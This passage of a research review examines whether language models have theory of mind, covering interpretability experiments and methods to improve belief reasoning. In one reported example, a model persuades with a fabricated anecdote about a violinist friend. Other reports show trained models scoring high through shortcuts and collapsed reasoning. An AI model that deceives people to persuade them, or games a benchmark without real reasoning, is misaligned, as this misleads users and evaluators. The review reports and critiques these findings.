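Riemer and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B, an older model, played rock-paper-scissors poorly even when they told it the opponent's next move. Its regret was 0.24 per round, three times that of the learning program. Stressing that it should maximise its reward reduced this to 0.15. Because the model had been given the opponent's move, the remaining errors came from choosing badly rather than from misunderstanding the opponent.

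Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out practical difficulties by checking that agents could complete each task when they all knew one another's secrets. They then examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what, such as withholding a fact or asking a partner to work in a room the partner could not enter. The check rules out agents that cannot perform basic actions such as opening a fridge, but the failures could still come from poor planning, because agents that already know every secret do not need to plan who should tell what to whom. For example, an agent may know what its partner is missing and still waste its only message.

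Models that control bodies can fail even earlier. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether small open models could use movement, gaze, facial expressions and speech to guide or mislead another player about which of two boxes held a reward. Most could not consistently direct their movements and gaze towards a box. A system with a purpose-built module for reasoning about minds succeeded, so the task is possible. But that system also differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the others failed because they lacked theory of mind.

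Failures in practical work also often don't clearly involve reasoning about minds. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) studied records of teams of AI agents, most of them writing software, that earlier researchers had found to be poorly coordinated. They tried to turn each failure into a question about what a teammate knew or believed and what the agent should have done about it. In one successful conversion, a coder had entered hours and minutes in a field that accepts only the hour, and a tester had checked the schedule without noticing the coder's mistaken belief about the format.

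Only 39 of 242 records (16%) produced a clear question of this kind. Ishfaq and Melo had set aside another 258 records of agents solving maths problems, because the "teammate" only ran code and had no beliefs to track. They also trained a small model on the 39 questions, but the training barely changed it, so the attempt does not show whether such questions could help.

A modified version of EnactToM could better separate the two explanations by keeping the private information and message limits but giving each agent a correct, constantly updated list of what its partners know. If the agents then completed most of the hard tasks, their main problem would have been keeping track of what their partners knew. If they still failed, it would have been deciding how to use that information.

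## What happens inside the models

A model's answers and its moves in a game do not show how it arrived at them. Researchers can look for this inside models whose developers publish the full network, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They can record the network's activity while it processes a story, change parts of that activity and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models such as GPT-5.

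### Finding information and testing whether a model uses it

A language model turns each token of a story into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. It uses the last token's final list to score every token that could come next. The highest-scoring token is the model's most likely answer.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, weights each by how well it matches, and copies information mainly from those with high weights. At the word "she", for example, a head might copy information from "Sally". Qwen2.5-14B, which several of these studies use, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in all.

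A linear probe is a formula for reading a fact from this activity. Researchers label many stories, for instance by whether the main character's belief is true, and find the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the two groups. They then test it on new stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), probes on the heads of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could detect both the main character's belief and that of an all-knowing reader. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that later work found the reader's belief even in a model with 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but that characters' beliefs were harder to identify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the traces of characters' beliefs changed with details of the prompt that should not matter.

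A probe can find information in a model's activity that the model does not use. Stories about false beliefs, for example, often contain phrases such as "while she is away", and a probe can pick up traces of those words even if they play no part in the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answers change. When the 2024 team pushed the heads' activity in the direction their probe had found, the models' answers about beliefs changed, even on tasks the probe had not been trained for. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes a similar test on models that also process images. But changing the activity artificially can put a network into a state that no real story would produce.

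In activation patching, researchers run a model on one story in which Sally misses the marble's move and another in which she watches it. They copy part of the activity, such as the output of one attention head, from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "the basket" instead of "the box", the copied part affects the answer. Repeating this across heads and layers shows where the information is, and carefully chosen stories can show what kind it is.

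### Looking up what a character knows

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to trace how a model reaches an answer from start to finish. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character cannot know.

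Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model places one copy of a label beside a piece of information and another copy at the point where that information will be needed. An attention head then matches the two copies and retrieves the information. This suits a model that processes a story before it receives the question.

The labels record order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of each. The table shows how Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

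| Layers | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The activity at "Carla" and "cup" includes their labels: second character, second container. |
| 33–38 | The activity at "coffee" includes both of those labels and its own: second drink. This binds the three together. |
| By 34 | Copies of the labels for Carla and the cup reach the last token of the prompt. |
| 34–52 | Those copies have matched the ones at "coffee", so the last token now has the label "second drink". |
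| 52–56 | The model uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". |

The best evidence for these labels is an answer that is wrong for both stories in a pair. In one story, beer is the first drink and Carla's coffee is the second. In the other, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and there is no beer. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activity from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activity already encoded the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the activity must have encoded something like "the first drink" rather than "tea".

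Some stories also state who can see whom. If Carla can observe Bob, the correct answer about what she thinks is in the bottle changes from "unknown" to "beer". To study how the model uses this information, the researchers copied activity from a story in which one character can see the other into one in which they cannot. Up to about layer 23, replacing the activity at the sentence about who sees whom was enough to change the answer. After layer 31, replacing it at the question and answer was enough. In between, the answer changed only when both were replaced. This would be expected if the model were matching two markers, one at each location, because replacing only one leaves them mismatched. This matching step probably brings in Bob's label, so that the model treats his actions as known to Carla, but this can't be confirmed using stories with only two characters.

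Prakash and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-14B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. But in the stories described here, each container is filled only once, so a character may not know what is in it but never holds an outdated belief about it. The models could also use much of the same mechanism to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which is not a question about minds. The researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, another set of theory of mind stories. They analysed only stories whose questions the models answered correctly, so their account does not explain the models' mistakes.

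### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the mechanism models use to answer questions about beliefs is specific to minds. They gave Qwen2.5-14B matched prompts about beliefs, photographs and computer code, and repeated some of the analyses on Google's Gemma-2-27B. In each prompt, something records a fact, the fact changes, and the model is asked about the record.

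| Task | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it? *Elm Avenue* | Alice watches Bob move the truck before she drives away. *Juniper Lane* |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it. Where does the picture show it? *Elm Avenue* | The photographer takes the picture after the move. *Juniper Lane* |
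| Python code | List b is a separate copy of list a. The program then changes an item in a. What is that item in b? *The old value* | List b is just another name for list a. *The new value* |

Researchers used patching to separate heads that register whether a record is out of date from heads that fetch the answer. For example, in one story Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in another she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. In both stories, she thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue. If a head carries the information that her belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards "Juniper Lane", where the truck started in the second story. Because "Juniper Lane" is the wrong answer to both stories, a head with this effect cannot just be passing on an answer.

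The causal mediation score measures the size of this push:

s = [f\*(c) − f\*(t)] − [f(c) − f(t)]

Here f and f\* are the model's scores for an answer before and after patching. The correct answer is t, and c is the answer that patching should move the model towards if the head carries the relevant information. If "Juniper Lane" scores 4 points below "Elm Avenue" before patching and 1 point below it afterwards, s is 3.

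Sahin and colleagues calculated this score for all 1,920 heads. The heads that registered an out-of-date belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35. For pairs of stories that differed only in the answer, the important heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the stories differed in both ways, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its new score with a correlation of 0.98 across heads. The model therefore seems to first detect that the belief differs from reality and then retrieve the old or the current location.

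The few heads that matter most for detecting divergence are largely the same in all three tasks. The heads' scores for detecting divergence, with negative scores set to zero, had a correlation of 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. Most heads have little effect on any task, so these correlations mainly reflect that overlap.

A steering experiment then tested whether the signal itself is interchangeable between tasks. Sahin and colleagues measured how average activity in 22 of the belief heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date records in each task. They then added each difference to the heads' output on all three kinds of prompt. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of adding the task's own difference.

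| Prompts | Difference from beliefs | Difference from photographs | Difference from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photograph tasks changed answers about Alice's belief at least as much as one taken from belief tasks, and even a signal from Python list tasks produced most of the effect. Transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker, so the tasks share a signal, but the model doesn't use it in the same way in each.

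How this signal leads to an answer is less certain. Altering it just before the last few layers made the answer-fetching heads shift their attention from one location to the other, which suggests that it directs their attention. But removing the signal on false-belief stories lowered accuracy only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as a random change of the same size, so the model probably has other routes to the answer. Adding it to true-belief stories had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random change lowered it only to 85.8%.

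In every story, the out-of-date answer is the location mentioned first, so the heads might be detecting which location came first rather than whether a belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues ruled out some versions of this shortcut using code prompts in which the correct answer always appeared at the same position, and found that the heads still affected the answer. They did not run the same check on stories.

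### Comparison with the human brain

Brain scans have led many neuroscientists to think that part of the human brain is specialized for reasoning about minds. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also varies with what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. But in 2011, Callejas and colleagues questioned whether comparing beliefs with photographs tests theory of mind or working memory.

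The human and model results conflict less than they seem to. Brain-scan studies compare activity during two tasks, which cancels out whatever the tasks share. People could therefore have both a general mechanism for outdated records and a brain region specialised for beliefs. Sahin and colleagues looked for and found shared parts in models, but they acknowledge that a model could also have parts specific to beliefs.

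Two teams have applied the brain-scan method to models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used ten false-belief stories and ten photograph stories to find the 1% of units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded most strongly to beliefs. Switching these units off in 11 language models did not lower scores on theory of mind benchmarks significantly more than switching off random units. Switching off units found with arithmetic problems lowered scores more.

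Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had more success in *On Emergent Social World Models*, which used 1,400 new stories and questions. Across 20 models, switching off the units they identified lowered theory of mind scores more than switching off the least responsive units did. Switching off the identified units also lowered scores on pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) and made the models worse at keeping track of objects. The larger set of stories may explain why this team found an effect, but neither result suggests that the models have units used only for reasoning about minds.

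In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer separation. They built a system of AI agents that designs and runs its own experiments on models. Each prompt states a belief outright, for example that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then asks either what James believes or where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on factual questions stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%.

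This model uses different heads for a stated belief and a known fact. However, it can report James's belief by copying "Los Angeles" from the prompt, and the same head might also copy the wrong city from a sign or newspaper if the prompt mentioned one. Without a test of such cases, the result does not show that the head is specific to beliefs.

### A few sensitive parameters

Researchers have also looked for parts of a model dedicated to theory of mind by changing its parameters. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small change to each parameter would worsen a model's performance on false-belief tasks. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive ones with an average value. They altered at most 0.005% of the parameters in any part of a model,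 then tested it on tasks from Kosinski's study.

| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% |

Random changes had no such effect. But Wu and colleagues tried many amounts of change for each model and reported the most harmful one, so the reported drops are larger than a typical change would produce.

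The damage also extended beyond false beliefs. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B improved from 87.5% to 96% on false-belief stories about mislabelled containers, but fell from 89.5% to 66.5% when someone had told the character what was inside. It had become more likely to answer that characters were wrong. Most of the altered models also did worse on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning and repeated text less accurately.

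Wu and colleagues traced these problems to how the models track word order. Most of the models use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of a token's activity by an angle that depends on the token's position. The sensitive parameters affect the parts of the activity that this method relies on most. Jamba does not use the method, and the researchers found no parameters in it that clearly harmed theory of mind when altered. The sensitive parameters are better described as helping a model track positions in a text, which it needs to do to follow any story about who saw what.

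### When the ability appears during training

Some developers also publish copies of a model saved at different points in its training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested such copies from two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. In one of its 192 passages, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model has to favour "garage" over "fridge".

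Only large models trained on a great deal of text did well. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo model did too, despite having more training data. The two larger OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved only late in the main stage of training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 first beat chance on false beliefs after 12.5% of its training data, about 25 times as much as it needed for grammar. In both cases, the models had by then trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

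In the *Mechanist* experiment, Pythia-1B could report a belief stated in the prompt after less than 2% of its training. Working out a belief from what someone saw is evidently much harder, since no Pythia model learned to do it.

Even the largest OLMo model succeeded partly by responding to the word "thinks". At the end of the main training stage, it beat chance on false beliefs only when the passage ended with "David thinks", and did worse than chance when it ended with David going to get the wine. "Thinks" also led it to choose the garage even when David had seen Marta move the wine. Post-training greatly improved its answers about where a mistaken David would go, but did not remove the effect of "thinks". Writers often use the word when someone is wrong, so the model may have learned this association as a shortcut.

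Rivière and colleagues then checked whether the 13-billion-parameter model understood the basic facts of the passages. It learned to identify where the object was at the start and the end before it learned to answer questions about beliefs, as one would expect if the first ability supports the second. But it could not reliably identify who had first put the object in its place. It also tended to answer that Marta thought the wine was in the garage, although she had moved it to the fridge herself. A model that tracked the story coherently would not make this mistake, so this one had probably learned several partly separate skills.

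### Whether a general mechanism counts against theory of mind

The results of Sahin and colleagues are evidence, though not proof, that the models they tested lack theory of mind, if theory of mind requires machinery used only for minds. But using a general mechanism doesn't by itself count against a model if theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states and use them to predict behaviour. The model would still need to handle the ways in which beliefs differ from photographs, using that mechanism and whatever else it has.

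Unlike a photograph of the food truck, Alice's belief about where it is changes if Bob phones to say he has moved it and she trusts him. Whether she drives to Juniper Lane also depends on whether she still wants tacos. Detecting that a record is out of date helps predict what Alice will do, but some other process has to work out what she has learned and what she wants. The visibility lookback partly explains how a model works out what someone has learned, but none of these experiments explains how models reason about wants.

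The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Apart from Llama-3.1-405B, the models are fairly small, and all of them are well behind the best current ones. They answered questions about short stories, usually with two possible answers, without writing their reasoning first. A reasoning model that first writes "Alice did not see the truck move" can use that sentence when it answers, so it may rely on different attention heads or use the same ones at a different point.

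Sahin and colleagues propose harder stories to test how far the general mechanism extends. In one, a character sees an object move and is later told, wrongly, that it is in its old place. Her true belief becomes false, although the object has not moved since she looked. Other stories would require the model to answer second-order questions, such as what Alice believes Bob thinks. If patching the same heads changed the model's answers to these stories too, the mechanism would cover much more of what people do when they reason about minds. If the model answered correctly but patching those heads had no effect, researchers would have reason to look for another mechanism.

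## Experiments that try to improve reasoning about minds

Researchers have tried to improve models' answers about minds by splitting the task into steps, altering the models' internal activity, and training them further. Most report large gains on the benchmarks they used. It is less clear whether a model that improves on one set of stories also improves on others, as it should if it has become better at reasoning about minds.

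### Hiding what a character does not know

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, which splits a question about a character's beliefs into two prompts. The first prompt gives the model the story and asks which events the character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the original question. The method is based on simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

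In one example, a woman making a customer's latte fills a cup with whole milk. A man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and she then adds cinnamon. When asked which latte she thinks the customer got, a model that has read the whole story often gives the real one, oat milk and cinnamon. The filtered story, which includes only the events she knows about, mentions only whole milk and cinnamon, so a model that reports what is in it will answer correctly.

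The table shows scores on false-belief questions from two benchmarks. ToMi uses computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, and BigToM uses everyday stories that GPT-4 helped write. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Told to reason step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigToM | 41.0% | 56.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3.5, ToMi | 67.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
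| GPT-4, BigToM | 89.0% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4, ToMi | 25.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |

SimToM helped in every case except where step-by-step reasoning had already brought GPT-4 above 90%. The gain seems to come from removing the events that the character didn't see. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into one prompt, GPT-3.5's score fell to 58.8% on ToMi and 50.8% on BigToM. It fell even further when they kept two prompts but used the first to ask for general reasoning. Saxena and colleagues used an adaptation that leaves the whole story in the second prompt and tells the model to rely only on its notes, so the events it is supposed to ignore are still in the prompt.

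Wilf and colleagues also had four people filter out the parts of each story that the character did not know about. GPT-3.5 then scored 96% on both benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that current models could nearly solve these tests if they were as good as people at taking a character's perspective. But the filtered question no longer involves a false belief, so the score shows that GPT-3.5 could answer a simple reading question after people had done the reasoning about minds.

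A version that included three worked examples from ToMi raised GPT-3.5's score on BigToM from 70.5% to 90.5%, even though BigToM's stories are quite different from ToMi's. This is better evidence that models can learn to filter.

The method filters the story for only one character, so if the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look, the model gets Anne's view of events but still has to work out Sally's. It also needs a story that states everything that happened. Wilf and colleagues tried it on 30 questions about real-life texts that required the model to infer what people were thinking. In one, a blogger wondered why a love interest had not replied, and GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that the person was busy with schoolwork. In another, it based a detailed account of someone's perspective on a premise it had made up.

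### Working backwards from what someone does

When a story doesn't state what someone knows, their actions may be the best clue. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, built a system that uses this clue by assuming that people act sensibly given what they believe and want. In a simplified form that leaves out the person's earlier beliefs, AutoToM calculates

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) · P(b | o) · P(o | s) · P(g)

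Here b is a possible belief, s is the real situation and a is what the person did. The sum runs over everything the person might have observed (o) and every goal they might have (g). A belief gets a high probability if the person could easily have formed it from what they saw and someone with that belief would probably have acted as they did.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM first used only the state of the roses, what Kavya might have seen and what she believed, and it gave a 50% probability that she thought the roses were fresh. It then added her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and the fact that she had started to arrange the roses.

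Suppose, using invented numbers, that a florist with this goal would start arranging the roses 80% of the time if she thought they were fresh and 5% of the time if she thought they were damaged. The probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh is then

(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.94

AutoToM decides whether to add a mental variable, such as a goal, by calculating

U = −H − α|M|

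H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is a fixed penalty for each. Adding Kavya's goal lowers the entropy from 0.69 (at 50%) to 0.22 (at 94%), so it raises U as long as α is below 0.47. If the answer is still too uncertain after such additions, AutoToM looks at earlier events in the story.

Most readers wouldn't need this calculation, because the story says the monkey came in "unbeknownst to her". AutoToM is more useful when a text describes only what people do. The table compares it with SimToM, using GPT-4o as the language model for both. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM combine text with video, and the researchers first converted the video into text.

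| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | With SimToM | With AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 77.5% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 47.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 65.4% | 80.9% |

AutoToM's biggest gain was on MMToM-QA, which passed the shortcut audit by Zhong and colleagues, so known shortcuts are unlikely to explain the gain. But some of AutoToM's developers had also helped create MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, each of which came with an earlier Bayesian method, so these benchmarks may suit the Bayesian approach better than most situations do. Filtering can also hurt performance, as SimToM lowered GPT-4o's scores on two benchmarks.

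AutoToM still relies on the language model to extract the events, list possible beliefs and estimate each probability. The Bayesian formula only combines these estimates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes suggests irrelevant beliefs or misjudges how likely an action is. This may explain why the method helped a weaker model less. When Zhong and colleagues used it with Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, it scored 56.9%, compared with 46.4% for the model alone and 49.7% with SimToM.

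### Changing what the model passes on

Both of these methods leave the model itself unchanged and require extra steps for every question. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) instead tried to change the model's internal activity so that it would use in conversation what it infers about other people. In one of their examples, two campers are dividing up food, water and firewood. A model correctly says that its partner wants firewood, but then offers water.

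CoSToM uses two copies of the same model. The first reads the conversation, and the researchers copy its activity at one layer into the second. The second copy then has to answer a question about the speakers, such as how much each camper wants each item, without seeing the conversation itself. Training reduces the loss

L = −log P(y′ | h, q)

where q is the question, y′ is the correct answer and h is the activity from the first copy. If the second copy gives the correct answer a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. At 90%, the loss is 0.11.

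The second copy stays fixed during training. Training uses the loss to adjust small sets of added parameters in the first copy, from its first layer up to the one that supplies the activity. The first copy learns to pass on activity from which the second can infer what people believe, want and intend. To get a reply, the researchers give the second copy an instruction to negotiate instead of a question. CoSToM combines steering and training, since it changes the activity by adjusting parameters on labelled conversations.

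Before training, Li and colleagues used the two copies to look for the layers that hold information about mental states. The second copy correctly identified the first camper's wishes 41% of the time with activity from layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, but only 2% of the time with activity from layer 24. The researchers concluded that this information is mainly in the early layers. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Sahin and Prakash and their colleagues, who traced answers about beliefs mostly to middle and later layers.

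The results may be compatible, because activity in the earliest layers is still close to the words of the conversation. The second copy could use it much like text and do the reasoning itself. It scored 37% with activity from layer 0, almost as high as the ordinary model's 40%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which again found the most usable information in early layers. But a probe can detect a word such as "firewood" before the model has worked out who wants it.

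Training made the second copy much more accurate. With layer 24, for example, its accuracy on the first camper's wishes rose from 2% to 51%. Li and colleagues then tested whether this led to better replies in 100 negotiation dialogues and 200 persuasion dialogues. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, that three graduate students gave Llama-3-8B's replies. The comparison method trained added parameters on the same data without keeping the second copy fixed.

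| Task and method | Understanding of the other person | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, ordinary prompt | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 |
| Negotiation, comparison method | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 |
| Negotiation, CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 |
| Persuasion, ordinary prompt | 0.165 | 0.520 | 0.310 |
| Persuasion, comparison method | 0.485 | 0.790 | 0.670 |
| Persuasion, CoSToM | 0.715 | 0.805 | 0.740 |

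CoSToM's largest advantage was in understanding the other person, but a reply could get full marks for this only if it described the other person's state of mind explicitly, with phrases such as "You believe that...". A reply with no psychological language got zero, so a negotiator who understood that her partner was cold and simply offered firewood would get no credit. CoSToM's advantage over the comparison method in negotiating strategy was only 0.035, and GPT-5.1, which also scored the replies, rated the comparison method slightly higher.

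The judges also rated single replies, not whole conversations. No one measured whether CoSToM reached better deals or changed anyone's mind. Even a higher success rate at persuasion wouldn't show that the model had behaved well. In a reply that Li and colleagues present as a good example, the model supports its case with a made-up story about a friend who is a classical violinist.

### A gain that stays below chance

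In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) used a simpler kind of steering on Google's Gemma-3-4B. They recorded the model's activity on correct and incorrect answers to questions from BigToM. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her knowing. The correct answer is that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Chulo and Joshi took the typical difference in activity between correct and incorrect answers, then added it to the model's activity while it answered 1,000 false-belief questions.

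Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have turned about 75 correct answers into wrong ones.

The gain may not reflect better reasoning about beliefs. Chulo and Joshi tested only stories in which the character is wrong, so steering could have raised the model's score just by making it more likely to assume that characters are mistaken. Including versions in which the character is right would have revealed this, as it did in Kosinski's study. The steering data also came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and Chulo and Joshi do not say whether any stories appeared in both.

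To find out what steering had changed, Chulo and Joshi trained probes to detect 45 kinds of mental activity, using short first-person texts that Gemma had written. After steering, the probes detected more perception of emotion and less questioning of assumptions. They concluded that emotional understanding is the basis of successful perspective-taking in language models. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because they did not change the emotional activity on its own to see whether answers improved. The increase in emotional activity may have been a side effect of the steering.

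### Rewarding correct answers

Post-training could improve a model's reasoning about minds without requiring extra steps later. Researchers have tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues used the reward

R = R_format + R_accuracy

The model gets one point for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, and another if the answer is correct. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning makes sense.

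Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question. The model writes a group of eight, and each response i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all eight responses have the right format but only two have the correct answer. Those two score 2 and the other six score 1, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the two correct ones, including their reasoning, and less likely to write responses like the others. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the accuracy reward does not change the model.

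To keep a few lucky answers from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update. It maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the probability of response i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing more from a good response once it has become 20% more likely. GRPO usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Zhong and colleagues left this out when training on text alone.

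### High scores with little reasoning

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, applied GRPO and supervised fine-tuning to five small Qwen2.5 models. They trained each model on 3,200 questions, some from ExploreToM and some in the style of Hi-ToM. The Hi-ToM-style training questions went no higher than third order. The table shows how the models did on new fourth-order questions.

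| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the same questions. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have become far better than GPT-4o at tracking beliefs nested four deep, and its reasoning suggests that it did not. After reinforcement learning, the two smallest models often just repeated their answer or the structure of the prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

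They place the 3-billion-parameter model in the same group, but the evidence is mixed. Its responses became shorter, yet GPT-4.1's rating of its reasoning rose from 0.42 to 0.60 out of 1. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long responses, and the long-context version's rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72.

The researchers also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which had scored 30.5% on the fourth-order questions alone. It scored 77.3% with the reasoning of the larger, long-context model, minus its conclusion, and 55.8% with the reasoning of the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's reasoning therefore contained more information that another model could use.

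Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though it gave the models only answers to copy. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may not need explicit reasoning about minds to succeed on these benchmarks. But supervised fine-tuning reduced the models' scores on school maths problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning did not lower them.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests a reason for this difference. It compared the two methods on identical data and found that supervised fine-tuning quickly created many specialised internal features, while reinforcement learning kept most of the original model's features. The paper studied reasoning in general rather than reasoning about minds. The models in Lu and colleagues' experiment may also have stopped working through maths problems because they had learned to give only the final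 answer.

### Improvement on one benchmark at a time

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested whether gains in theory of mind carry over to benchmarks not used in training. The study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. All seven resulting models did much better on the benchmarks they were trained on. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the original model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step.

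Training a model on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 27% to 91.5%, but the improvement did not carry over to a new type of question about the same kind of conversation. When the model had to list who knew something, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43% before training. A model that had learned to track who was present in the conversation should have improved on both.

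The results on Hi-ToM were even stranger. After training on first- to third-order questions, the model did better as the questions became more deeply nested, scoring 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order. The pattern was even clearer in a model trained only on fourth-order questions.

| Order of question | Untrained | Trained only on fourth order | Chance that the first person to leave is named |
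|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 35.0% | 20% |
| Second | 48.3% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Third | 29.2% | 73.3% | 60% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 85.8% | 80% |

The last column suggests that the model may always answer with where the object was when the first person left, whoever the question is about. In a simple story like the one about the pear, this is correct whenever the question names that person. With five characters, the first to leave is named in 20% of questions about one randomly chosen person and 80% of questions about four different people. The rule would also sometimes be right by luck, which could explain scores somewhat above these figures.

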